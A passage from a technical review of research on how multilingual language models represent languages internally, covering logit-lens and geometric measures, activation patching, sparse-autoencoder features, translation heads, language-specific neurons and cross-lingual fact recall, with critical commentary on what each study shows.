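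The position method also found more of the question's language and less English than decoding did, especially in the third quarter of the layers. The gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. The position method also detected mixing between languages in earlier layers. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its confidence in any one language fell sharply near the first layers and recovered from the middle onwards, while the decoding results mostly changed later. In Apertus, its confidence stayed low until the late layers, and when the method picked the wrong language in that model, it was almost always one other than English. In OLMo-2, which was trained mainly on English, the method could tell the languages apart in nearly every layer.

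The two methods often disagreed about the dominant language throughout the training of OLMo-2 and Apertus, the two models for which Bayazit and colleagues had intermediate versions. The subject of the questions made little difference, and neither did further training to follow instructions, which the researchers had expected to increase the role of English.

This is good evidence that "the language of a hidden state" depends partly on how researchers measure it, but it does not show that the position method is right. That method identifies French states by comparing them with the model's own states for French text. If French text always produced English-like states, the French and English states would overlap, and the method would classify them as a mixture instead of as English. Mixing is therefore compatible with both a pivot and an interlingua. Clear separation, as in OLMo-2, is more informative,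 because under the strict version of either view, translations would have the same state. Bayazit and colleagues note that nobody knows the true language of any state, and that they did not test the states' causal effects.

### How a measurement can lose the language

The position method has another weakness. Before fitting the clouds, Bayazit and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the directions that account for 98% of their variation. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) show in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* that this step can discard the information that identifies the language.

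Anisotropy means that hidden states are spread unevenly, with most pointing in similar directions and most of the variation in a few dimensions. Suppose one number in each state ranges from −100 to 100 for reasons unrelated to language, and another is 1 in English and −1 in French. The first number accounts for more than 99.9% of the variation, so a method that keeps 98% of the variation discards the second number, even though it identifies the language perfectly.

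Holmström and colleagues found this in real models when they examined 21 from five families, using a score based on the same kind of clouds. In every model where the score indicated strong sharing, two of the 1,024 or more dimensions were enough to reach 98% at the layer where the score peaked. At such layers, a classifier that used only the retained dimensions identified the language no better than chance, while one that used the discarded dimensions was right 96–99% of the time. The score could also be misleadingly low. XGLM-4.5B scored 0.03, the same as the mostly English OPT-6.7B, although it was much better at applying training in English to tasks in other languages.

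A simpler measure worked better. It checks whether the nearest neighbours of a token's full hidden state come from other languages. Across the 21 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well English training carried over to other languages. It can't show whether the shared space is English, however, because it only measures sharing between languages.

Holmström and colleagues did not test the logit lens, Llama-2, Aya-23 or Apertus, so it isn't clear how much the problem affects Bayazit and colleagues' results. It could explain some of the early mixing, but it can't easily explain why the position method favoured the question's own language in later layers, because losing the language would have reduced that language's score as well as English's.

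### The language of written reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The language of these steps is visible, but it doesn't establish how the hidden states represent meaning. A model could write English reasoning from language-neutral states, or Japanese reasoning from states biased towards English.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, which translate a request into English, plan in English and then answer. Two models still did this more than 99% of the time after being directly told to stop. Once the researchers controlled for length, removing the English step made three of the four models less consistent across languages, although it had first seemed to make the agents more consistent. The exception was the model that used English least. The written English therefore seems to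 help these models, which is better evidence of a pivot than English words in a lens, but this pivot is in the text, where the model can read its own translation.

Models may select their output language quite late in the network. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first reasoning token in three models. Qwen-3 shifted to English earlier than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, which had similar results until the last few layers. There, Swallow shifted to English, while CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, shifted away from it. The paper presents this as only suggestive, because the logit lens does not test causes.

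Tamo and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the language of answers. Qwen-3-32B answered exam questions in the intended language 45% of the time when the whole prompt was in one language, and only 8% of the time when the instructions were in English. But English instructions raised its accuracy from 52% to 60.5%. Retraining the final layers, 3–5% of the parameters, raised the share of answers in the intended language above 98% without reducing accuracy. A model can therefore fail to answer in the intended language even when it can do the task.

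Researchers can also set the reasoning language by starting the model's reasoning with a short phrase in that language. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, did this in 15 languages while keeping the final answers in English. They asked each open-ended question 15 times and counted the distinct kinds of answer. Qwen3-8B gave an average of about 4.3 kinds when it reasoned in English and 5.4 in other languages. The increase was large for Hebrew and very small for Chinese. Ratings of answer quality fell by about one point out of 100.

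The language a model reasons in affects which ideas come up, much as the language of an interview affects which memories bilinguals recall. Xu and Zhang also found that reasoning in different languages occupied separate regions at every layer they examined. A constant offset for each language would produce the same separation even if the concepts were shared.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested how much models depend on the written steps. They set the reasoning language in the same way, cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for the answer. Their score gives credit for correct answers that the text has not yet stated:

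score = ∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr, for r from 0 to 1

Here r is the fraction of the reasoning the model keeps, a(r) is its accuracy with that fraction, and g(r) is the share of its correct answers already in the text. On school mathematics, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems, it scored no more than 0.06 in any language. So on easy problems, the model had often reached the answer before writing it down. Some of this was memory, since it sometimes still gave the old answer after the researchers changed a number in the question.

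Liu and colleagues describe this hidden reasoning as centred on English, because hidden states resembled the English ones more in languages such as German and Chinese than in Swahili or Telugu. But similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't show that English is the centre. The model may also represent Swahili and Telugu less accurately because it was trained on less text in them.

The evidence from the lens has a similar gap, since readable English words do not show that the computation passes through English, even in Llama-2. The favoured language also changes with the training text. Llama-2 strongly favours English, LLM-jp often favours Japanese, and Apertus favours English only weakly. Multilingual models therefore do not generally work in English.

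## Whether shared representations cause what models say

The logit lens and the position method describe a model's hidden states without changing them, so they can't show whether the model uses the representations its languages share.

### Why similarity is not enough

Two languages can occupy the same part of a model's activity without sharing any meanings there. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) shows this with a model that learned arithmetic in two languages, each with its own symbols for the numbers 0 to 112. The arithmetic worked like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The model represented its answers in closely overlapping sets of directions in the two languages, but within those sets, the directions for matching numbers were mostly unrelated. After training on addition and subtraction, reading an answer with the other language's symbols scored 0.012, compared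 with about 0.009 for guessing.

This is because arithmetic alone doesn't reveal which symbols match. If someone doubles every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is still true. Doubling leaves only zero unchanged, and zero was also the exception in the model, with a score of 0.66. Real texts contain far more clues about which words correspond, but a measure of overlap could still wrongly indicate sharing.

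Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether more similarity makes the parts of two languages more interchangeable. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a hidden state x into a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a feature's direction, each f is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time. Bogdanov and Huang had five models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages. For pairs of languages, they then swapped the values of the features active in both and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed.

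They also trained a second kind of autoencoder with a reward for finding similar features in different languages. In two Qwen models, this raised similarity and made swaps less disruptive at all 25 layers tested. In Gemma-3-4B, it also raised similarity, but swaps became more disruptive at all 16 layers. A higher similarity score is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can use one language's representations in place of another's.

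### Putting a book in place of a lemon

Activation patching directly tests whether shared representations cause a model's output by copying activity from one run of the model into another. Dumas and colleagues used it on Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. They used two prompts. The first gave five German words with their Italian translations, then the German word for "book", so the model should answer "libro". The second gave five French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word for "lemon", so the model should answer 柠檬.

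They copied the hidden state at the last position of the German prompt after a given layer and put it in the same place in the French prompt. The remaining layers then ran as usual. The answer depended on the layer:

| Layer patched | Most likely answer | What the copied state seems to contain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | Neither the output language nor the concept |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | The output language |
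| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | The output language and the concept |

In the early layers, the last position contains nothing specific to the translation, so the model can still get both the language (Chinese) and the concept (lemon) from the rest of the French prompt. From layer 12, the copied state specifies Italian but not yet the concept, so the model still takes "lemon" from the French prompt and outputs "limone". That is the correct answer to neither prompt, so the model can evidently determine the language separately from the concept. This doesn't rule out the transfer view, because a model could select Italian first and then apply a rule for translating French into Italian.

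To change the concept but keep the language, Dumas and colleagues patched a different position, the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model wrote the Chinese for "book". Later starts failed because the prompt's last position already held the concept of lemon. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that patching also has to start early in a bilingual English–Japanese model.

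They then ran the averaging test described earlier, with hidden states from five languages. The average worked better than a state from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from using more examples. The other models they tested, including Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Aya-23-8B, also did better with the average.

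Dumas and colleagues also inserted the averages into prompts for a definition rather than a translation. The model described the right concept about as well as when the prompt contained the word itself, and sometimes better.

This is strong evidence against the transfer view for simple words, although a model that used English as an intermediate language would also pass the test. Most of the concepts were easy to picture, like books and lemons, so their meanings are the most likely to match across languages.

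The order in which the model settled language and concept may not be general either, since Dumas and colleagues note that another group found the reverse when models recalled facts. *When Meanings Meet* repeated the patching on versions of EuroLLM saved during training and found that shared concept spaces arise early. This fits an interlingua better than a gradual move away from English, although languages could also share concepts through English early in training.

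### Shared features for number, gender and tense

Grammar is a harder test than concrete nouns because languages mark it so differently. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues looked for shared grammatical features in the mostly English Llama-3-8B and the multilingual Aya-23-8B. For each language and grammatical property, such as plural number, they trained a classifier to detect the property from the middle layer's hidden states. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

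Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, so shared grammar doesn't seem to require a balanced mixture of languages.

Brinkmann and colleagues next removed the features that were influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64%, so most of the drop came from a small set of very general features.

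But the classifiers are the researchers' tools and not part of the model, so removing the features a classifier reads will lower its accuracy even if the model never uses those features.

In a further experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues set a single shared feature to an artificial value while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish, for example to turn the present tense into the past. For some grammatical properties, this was often enough to change the translation, and it rarely altered other properties. For the rest, changing one feature often wasn't enough.

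So these features can influence the output in several languages. It is less certain that they normally do, because steering usually required values well outside the natural range. The researchers also had to adjust the strength for each language and property, and steering too strongly sometimes produced nonsense. Brinkmann and colleagues also noticed that some features with a large effect on the classifiers did not affect the model's writing in the same way.

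### The semantic hub

Wu and colleagues argue that models share meanings across languages and across text, code, arithmetic, images and sound. They take the name "semantic hub" from a neuroscience theory in which a region at the front of the temporal lobe combines meaning from sight, hearing and other sources.

The finding that translations have similar states in the middle layers comes from 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. It held after the researchers subtracted the average similarity of sentences that were not translations of each other, and it held even for BLOOM, which has no single dominant language.

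In one causal test, researchers steered Llama-3 with the difference between its hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" while it continued Spanish or Chinese texts. Steering with the English words changed the sentiment about as well as steering with their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, usually with little loss of fluency.

Schut and colleagues had found that English steering vectors generally worked best. The two results may differ because Schut and colleagues steered towards particular words, whereas many different words can convey a positive or negative mood. Steering can't show that the shared representations are language-neutral, because a model that translated Chinese into English internally would also respond to an English vector.

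Wu and colleagues present a similar experiment on sums as evidence that the hub affects reasoning. Given "4=1+", Llama normally continues with "3". They changed its hidden state using the difference between "two" and "three" in sums written out in English. At the best intervention strength, the model wrote "2+1" in more than 90% of cases, which kept the sum correct. This is good evidence that number words and digits share a representation, but weaker evidence about reasoning, because once the model had written "2", it could calculate the missing 1 from the text "4=1+2".

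### Antonyms in three languages

The "petit" experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku is more detailed than the steering experiments, because Lindsey and colleagues traced how groups of features affect one another on the way to the answer. They divided the task into an operation (finding the opposite), a word to apply it to ("small") and an output language, then changed each part separately:

| Part replaced | New features | Answer |
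|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small | Hot, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The same meaning in the new language |

The features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so neither the operation nor the word seems to need a separate mechanism for each language. But in all three languages, replacing the operation changed the answer only when the synonym features were about four times as active as in an ordinary synonym prompt. The features that Lindsey and colleagues identified are therefore probably only part of the mechanism. Their method also can't show how features change which tokens the model attends to, and one of the main steps from "opposite" to "large" seems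 to depend on such a change.

To see whether three short prompts were typical, they measured how many features a paragraph shares with its translation:

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in at least one

For example, if an English paragraph activates 60 features, its French translation activates 50, and 30 features are common to both, the overlap is 30/80, or about 0.38. Unrelated paragraphs served as a baseline. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which don't share a writing system. This suggests that larger models share more features across languages, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

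Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic, later noticed that longer texts have higher overlap. To test whether the measure mostly reflected stray activity, they compared the first and last sentences of English paragraphs with those of the French versions. The last sentences overlapped more with their translations than the first ones did, while unrelated last sentences overlapped less than unrelated first ones. Stray activity should have affected first and last sentences alike, so the model probably builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes a text. Because overlap rises with length, scores from texts of different lengths aren't comparable.

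English still had a special position in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The shared features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their French or Chinese equivalents. The French and Chinese words depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. When the prompt was in English, features for English quotation marks promoted the English word mainly by suppressing features that would have held it back.

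Here "large" looks more like a competitor that the model writes unless something in the prompt favours another language. On the go-between view, the English word would instead be a step on the way to "grand".

Shared representations also don't seem to require English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* describes models trained on different proportions of English and reports that shared mechanisms appeared even without English or any other dominant language.

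### The interlingua hypothesis

Brinton and colleagues (2026) apply these findings to translation. According to their interlingua hypothesis, a language model maps a sentence into a space of abstract features and generates the translation from it, using mostly the same machinery as for ordinary text. The hypothesis claims that the machinery is shared both between languages and between tasks. An interlingua in the older sense needs only sharing between languages, as in UNITRAN, whose machinery did nothing except translate.

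The evidence from translation scores mainly concerns sharing between languages. The sum of a source-language effect and a target-language effect explains 93% of the variation in BLEU for Llama-3.1-8B and 88% for Aya-23-8B. That still leaves typical errors of about 26% and 35% of the standard deviation of the scores (√0.068 and √0.121). Some of that error will be noise, and some could be real effects of particular language pairs.

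Brinton and colleagues looked for pair effects using the product of test scores, which would miss most of them, as explained earlier. There is some reason to expect such effects. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which covers 15 languages and four models, reports that models share mechanisms for syntax across languages, but that these transfer better between languages with similar structures. Additive scores are also compatible with translation through English.

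Translation quality depended much more on the target language than on the source. Average BLEU scores varied 9.3 times as much across target languages as across source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as much in Aya. One explanation is that models understand a language more easily than they write it. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes cases where a model's middle layers represent the right concept in languages the model handles well, but the model can't express it in a low-resource language. The difference may also come from BLEU, which counts matching words and could penalize some target languages more than others.

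Brinton and colleagues also tried to predict BLEU from tests within each language. Scores on translated exam questions explained 74% of the variation for Llama and 51% for Aya, while grammar scores explained 29% and 24%. How well the model predicted ordinary text explained at most 5%, although that is the most direct measure of competence in a language. This may be because the tokenizer divides up each language so differently. The exam result is hard to interpret, because a model that internally translated Hindi questions into English would score well only if it could translate Hindi.

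### The heads that matter for translation

The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, each of which moves information between positions in its own way. Brinton and colleagues wanted to know which heads make a correct translation more likely. For a correct translation r, they compared its probability after the sentence it translates with its probability after a different sentence:

M = log p(r | matching sentence) − log p(r | other sentence)

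A head's effect is the change in M when the head's activity switches from the value it has after the other sentence to the value it has after the matching one. Testing every head separately would take too many runs, so they estimated the effects from the slope of M:

effect ≈ (slope of M with respect to the head's activity) × (change in the head's activity)

They did this for all 56 directions between English, Spanish, German, French, Turkish, Arabic, Hindi and Hebrew, with 100 examples each. A few heads had much larger effects than the rest. In Llama, the strongest head in each direction had 60 to 162 times the effect of the median head. Nine of the ten heads with the largest translation-specific effects ranked among the top 30 in every direction, and the tenth did so in 55 of the 56. A head's effect also nearly always had the same sign across directions, so a head that favoured correct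 translations from French to Hindi usually did so from Turkish to English as well.

The ten strongest heads in Llama had only about a fifth of the effect when neither of the two sentences matched r, so the heads' effects were not just a result of writing fluently in the target language.

For each target language, Brinton and colleagues then replaced the activity of the ten heads that most favoured correct translations with its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages and both models, by about twice as much as when they did the same to random heads in the same layers. The models also became worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to exam questions, and this decline was again larger than with random heads.

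The same heads recur across language pairs, which is good evidence against separate machinery for each pair. The damage to question answering is weaker evidence of shared meaning, because a head could help with both tasks by fetching words from earlier in the prompt. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such heads, which concentrate on the words of the source text, and others that respond to cues such as the name of a language.

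The same heads hardly mattered for grammar. Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, as a difference in log probability. Before any heads were removed, the average was 8.64 for Llama and 7.08 for Aya. The table shows how it changed:

| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that most favour correct translations | −0.092 | −0.026 |
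| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that most favour incorrect translations | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Removing the heads that help translation affected the preference for grammatical sentences about as much as removing random heads. Removing the translation heads weakened the preference in all eight languages, which Brinton and colleagues emphasise, but removing random heads weakened it in seven of the eight in both models, so this consistency is weak evidence that the tasks overlap. The heads that hinder translation are better evidence, since removing them strengthened the preference in every language and removing random heads did not. However, the change was only 1–2% of the original preference.

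Other work suggests that some mechanisms are shared between languages but specific to translation. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) examines a vector that represents the task of translating. Removing it from models with 2–3 billion parameters made them worse at translating words into various languages, but left their performance on general tasks intact.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Translation Heads* that, across three model families and 20 translation directions, one small set of attention heads determined which language the model wrote in, and a different set preserved the sentence's meaning. Removing either set mainly damaged its own part of the task. Adjusting 1% of the relevant heads made the models translate without instructions about as well as with them.

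These results fit the idea of an interlingua, which also separates meaning from the language of the output. They count against the stronger claim that models translate entirely with general-purpose mechanisms. Brinton and colleagues instead expect models to use a mixture of mechanisms, some specific to translation.

### Learning Xhosa without translations

If a model already has a shared space, it should be able to learn to translate a new language mainly from more text in that language. Brinton and colleagues tested this with Xhosa, a South African language that is rare in training text. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B and TinyAya-3B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German. They trained other copies on Xhosa sentences paired with English translations.

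They emphasise the results for translation from Xhosa into English, but they also tested the opposite direction. The last column is the gain from ordinary text as a share of the gain from translations:

| Direction and model | BLEU before | After ordinary text | After translations | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa to English, Llama | 16.84 | 24.81 | 24.88 | 99% |
| Xhosa to English, TinyAya | 23.46 | 26.64 | 27.80 | 73% |
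| English to Xhosa, Llama | 1.39 | 2.49 | 4.25 | 38% |
| English to Xhosa, TinyAya | 2.47 | 4.00 | 3.79 | 116% |

The gains in translating Xhosa into English are impressive, and a model that needed a separate Xhosa–English mapping should not have made them so easily. But translating into English mainly tests whether the model can read Xhosa, since it already writes English well. Every score for translation into Xhosa stayed below 5, so the models could still barely do it after either kind of training, and the percentages there mean little.

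The comparison may also overstate the advantage of ordinary text, because only the training on ordinary text included material to stop the models forgetting other languages. Training on translations sometimes made the models worse. When Brinton and colleagues tried the same approach with Thai, it lowered Llama's English-to-Thai score from 15.2 to 10.3, while ordinary Thai text left the score almost unchanged. If a better mixture had made training on translations more effective, the 99% figure would be too high.

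Llama could also translate some Xhosa before the extra training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve an existing link between Xhosa and its other languages without more translations. It can't show how the link first formed, and Brinton and colleagues say that translations in the original training text may have been needed to form it.

### What translations in the training text contribute

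Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch. Each model had 1.35 billion parameters and learned English plus German, Spanish or French from web text. About 2% of the text was in documents that mixed two languages. Some were translations, such as thesis abstracts in two languages, but most switched between languages without translating anything.

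Removing all the mixed documents cut the average BLEU score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the translations raised it to 20.2, while putting back only the documents that switched languages raised it to 12.4. Scores on tests of understanding and reasoning in each language changed very little.

Part of the fall came from writing in the wrong language. When asked to translate from English into German, the model trained without mixed documents wrote German 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the model trained on everything. Even when it did write German, its translations were worse, with a BLEU score of 7.7 instead of 17.4. It often kept the general meaning but lost details, as when it translated "his kids" as "seine Familie" (his family).

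Shao and colleagues then checked how often the hidden state closest to that of a sentence or word was the one for its translation. At layer 12 of 24, the results were:

| | All documents | No mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Single words | 68.7% | 55.1% |

Whole sentences could end up close together without translations in the training text, though translations helped to line up individual words. This is good evidence that models can develop some shared meaning from separate texts in each language. However, all four languages use the Latin alphabet and share many names and words, which may have helped the model connect them. English and Xhosa also share an alphabet but far less vocabulary.

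The experiment also clearly shows that similarity does not guarantee the ability it seems to imply. Sentence similarity hardly changed, but the model's BLEU score fell by more than half.

Translations may help more when there are more of them in the training text. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on about 200 billion tokens. In the first stage of training, each document was joined to its translation. These models were better at both translation and general language understanding than models given the same amount of standard training. Shao and colleagues found almost no benefit for understanding, but translations made up only about 0.3% of their training text.

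## How far the sharing extends across languages, facts and trained behaviour

Most experiments that changed a model's hidden states used languages with plenty of training text, such as French, German and Chinese. Sharing could be much weaker in languages with less, such as Telugu or Yoruba. A model could also share the meanings of common words across languages without sharing facts or trained behaviours such as refusing harmful requests.

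### Neighbours in 31 languages

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models*, gave four models the same sentences in 31 languages, 13 of them low-resource. In the middle layers of Aya Expanse 8B, for example, the representations of English, Russian and Indonesian sentences mixed, while in the early and late layers most languages formed separate clusters. The models' activity was most similar for pairs of high-resource languages, and more similar within a language family or region than across families or regions.

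To measure the mixing, they took each sentence's ten nearest neighbours among the hidden states and calculated, for each language:

B (bridge) = share of its sentences whose neighbours include at least five other languages

R (reachability) = share of the other 30 languages that appear among the neighbours of any of its sentences

overlap = 2BR / (B + R)

If 60% of Thai sentences had neighbours from five or more languages, and the neighbours of all the Thai sentences together came from 24 of the 30 languages (80%), the overlap would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.69.

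The score measures how much languages mix, not whether their meanings match. The neighbours don't have to be translations, so a Thai sentence about rain surrounded by French sentences about football would also raise the score. The score can be low even when meanings match, if each language has a large constant offset.

Wilie and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems in one language and tested it in eleven. In some runs they kept the first 12 layers fixed, along with the token vectors and the output step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of the languages:

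| Training | English | German | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 | 11.6 |
| English | 43.2 | 37.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| English, early layers fixed | 46.8 | 35.2 | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Chinese | 27.6 | 19.6 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Chinese, early layers fixed | 37.2 | 29.6 | 12.4 | 17.2 |

Each language had 250 questions, so the drop in Swahili after English training is only three questions, while the drop in Bengali after Chinese training is 27. Ordinary training also lowered the overlap score from about the fourth layer onwards, but keeping the early layers fixed preserved it. This suggests that the model can use the same mathematical skill in Bengali as long as its early layers can still process Bengali. It doesn't show that the overlap itself helped, because keeping those layers fixed also preserved everything else they do.

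### English learned alongside another language

In *Double Trouble*, learning a second language changed how models with 310 million parameters represented English concepts. To compare two models, the researchers rotated one model's space to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as individual versus collective, and averaged the differences in position between the two models. They then subtracted the chance variation between English-only models.

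The median remaining difference was 0.16–0.18 when both models had seen the same amount of English, although the bilingual model had trained for twice as long. It was 0.32–0.53 when both had trained for the same number of steps, although the bilingual model had seen half as much English. Since the difference appeared in both comparisons, neither mismatch alone can easily explain it.

It is less clear how much the difference matters. The concepts' nearest neighbours hardly changed, with an average excess over chance variation of 0.015 (standard deviation 0.016). So the broad arrangement of English concepts seems to have survived while their positions on particular contrasts moved, as the modulated view would predict. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions. However, the researchers trained only one bilingual model per language in each condition and did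 not test whether the differences affected what the models wrote.

### Weinreich's types in language models

Basirat tested Weinreich's three types of bilingualism on small, older models, using 1,000 sentences in each of 21 languages. The test for coordinate bilingualism was how well a simple classifier could identify the language of a hidden state:

usable information = 1 − (uncertainty given the hidden state) / (uncertainty without it)

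With 21 equally common languages, the uncertainty about which language a word comes from is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, when the hidden state is unknown. If knowing the hidden state reduces this to 0.44 bits, the score is 0.9. In BLOOM and mGPT, which predict the next word, the score rose from layer to layer. In mBERT and XLM-R, which fill in missing words, it fell after the second layer and recovered only near the top. Basirat concluded that coordinate bilingualism dominates, with some compound bilingualism in the middle layers of the models that fill in words.

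This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a constant offset for each language would also give a high score. The same offset would explain Basirat's finding that hidden states reveal a word's language and part of speech together. Training a part-of-speech classifier on one language and testing it on another would be more informative.

The evidence against subordinate bilingualism is better. In BLOOM and mGPT, the hidden states for other languages moved away from those for English between the early and middle layers, whereas a model that translated everything into English should bring them closer. But both models learned from dozens of languages, so the result may not apply to a mostly English model like Llama-2.

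### What language-specific neurons do

Researchers usually find language-specific neurons by counting how often each neuron is active in each language, then selecting those active mainly in one. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) tested whether Llama-2-7B needs these neurons. When they silenced the Vietnamese ones, the model's accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test did not fall (37.2% before, 38.3% after).

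Le and Li then selected neurons by how much they contributed to the model's output. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons chosen this way reduced accuracy to 22.3%, about the same as guessing among four options. It also reduced accuracy on an English test from 45.8% to 35.2%, so English depends on many of the same neurons. The method failed for Chinese, where silencing the selected neurons did less damage than silencing random ones.

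Neurons that are active mainly in one language may be involved more in writing that language than in understanding it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that these neurons are mostly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes many language-specific neurons but none that controls the output language by itself.

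A direction that combines many neurons can control which language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), researchers pushed a Qwen model's hidden states from English towards Chinese at layer 18, and 99.4% of the characters it wrote were Chinese. A push of the same size in a random direction gave 2.7%. Removing the language direction while the model wrote Chinese had little effect in the early and middle layers, but at layer 24 it cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%.

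English may be a special case. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that removing two features specific to a language made Llama-3.1-8B worse at predicting text in that language but hardly affected other languages. Removing the English features had almost no effect even on English. The researchers suggest that English may be mixed up with general concepts, which would fit either a pivot or an interlingua that leans towards English. Alternatively, the two features may have missed most of what is specific to English.

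Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that the neurons active mainly in one language depend heavily on its writing system. They rewrote text from languages such as Hindi in Latin letters and identified the language-specific neurons again. The two scripts usually had less than 30% of their combined set of neurons in common, and there was almost no overlap with the English neurons. Shuffling the words of a sentence had less effect, and for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai, the overlap often stayed above 70%.

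Verma and colleagues conclude that multilingual models don't develop a unified interlingua. But their method selects neurons that distinguish between languages, so it would leave out any neuron that responds to the same meaning in all of them. The result is better evidence about how models identify languages than about how they represent meaning.

### Finding a fact and expressing it

A model that answers a question in English but not in Korean may have failed to find the fact, or it may have found it and failed to put it into Korean. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, tried to separate these failures in Llama-3.2-3B, using 2,862 facts in six languages. The model answered only 21.3% of the questions correctly. They used the logit lens to look for the correct English answer in the middle layers of the wrong cases:

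- In 21.7% of the errors, the English answer came out on top around layer 21, but the model never produced it in the language of the question.
- In the other 78.3%, the correct answer did not come out on top in either language.

The errors in the first group look like failures of expression. When Lu and colleagues asked the model only to translate the answers, it got 56.1% right. They then calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states when translating and when recalling facts, and added this difference while it answered questions. The share of correct English answers that it converted into correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

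The second group is harder to interpret. The model may never have learned some of the facts, and the lens would miss any that the model retrieved in a form unlike English. But the model had learned at least some of them, because a second adjustment, taken from prompts with worked examples, helped it retrieve more answers. The two adjustments together raised accuracy by an average of 19 points.

Other work gives examples of both kinds of failure. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that answers correctly but in English when asked in another language with the same script. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) separates questions that a model answers correctly only in English from those it answers correctly only in the original language. The second group is hard to explain on the go-between view, because a model that reached its facts through English should do at least as well when asked in English. The paper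 acknowledges that poor translations of the questions could also explain these cases.

### Wrong answers that average out

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, offer a different explanation. A model may favour the same answer in both languages but be less certain of it in one. Suppose the correct answer and two wrong ones have scores of 4, 2 and 1 in Hindi, giving probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the scores are half as large in Hebrew, the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The model will be wrong more often in Hebrew, but the most common of ten answers will usually be right. If it had no access to the fact in Hebrew, asking repeatedly would not help.

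Researchers tested five leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions from Wikipedia pages that existed in only one of the test's twelve languages. They asked each question ten times in each language. The gap between languages shrank as they combined more answers, and they estimate that about 90% of the questions fit their explanation for the gap. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when an Indian organisation was founded. The correct answer was 1992, and its replies averaged 1991.7 with a spread of 8.4 years.

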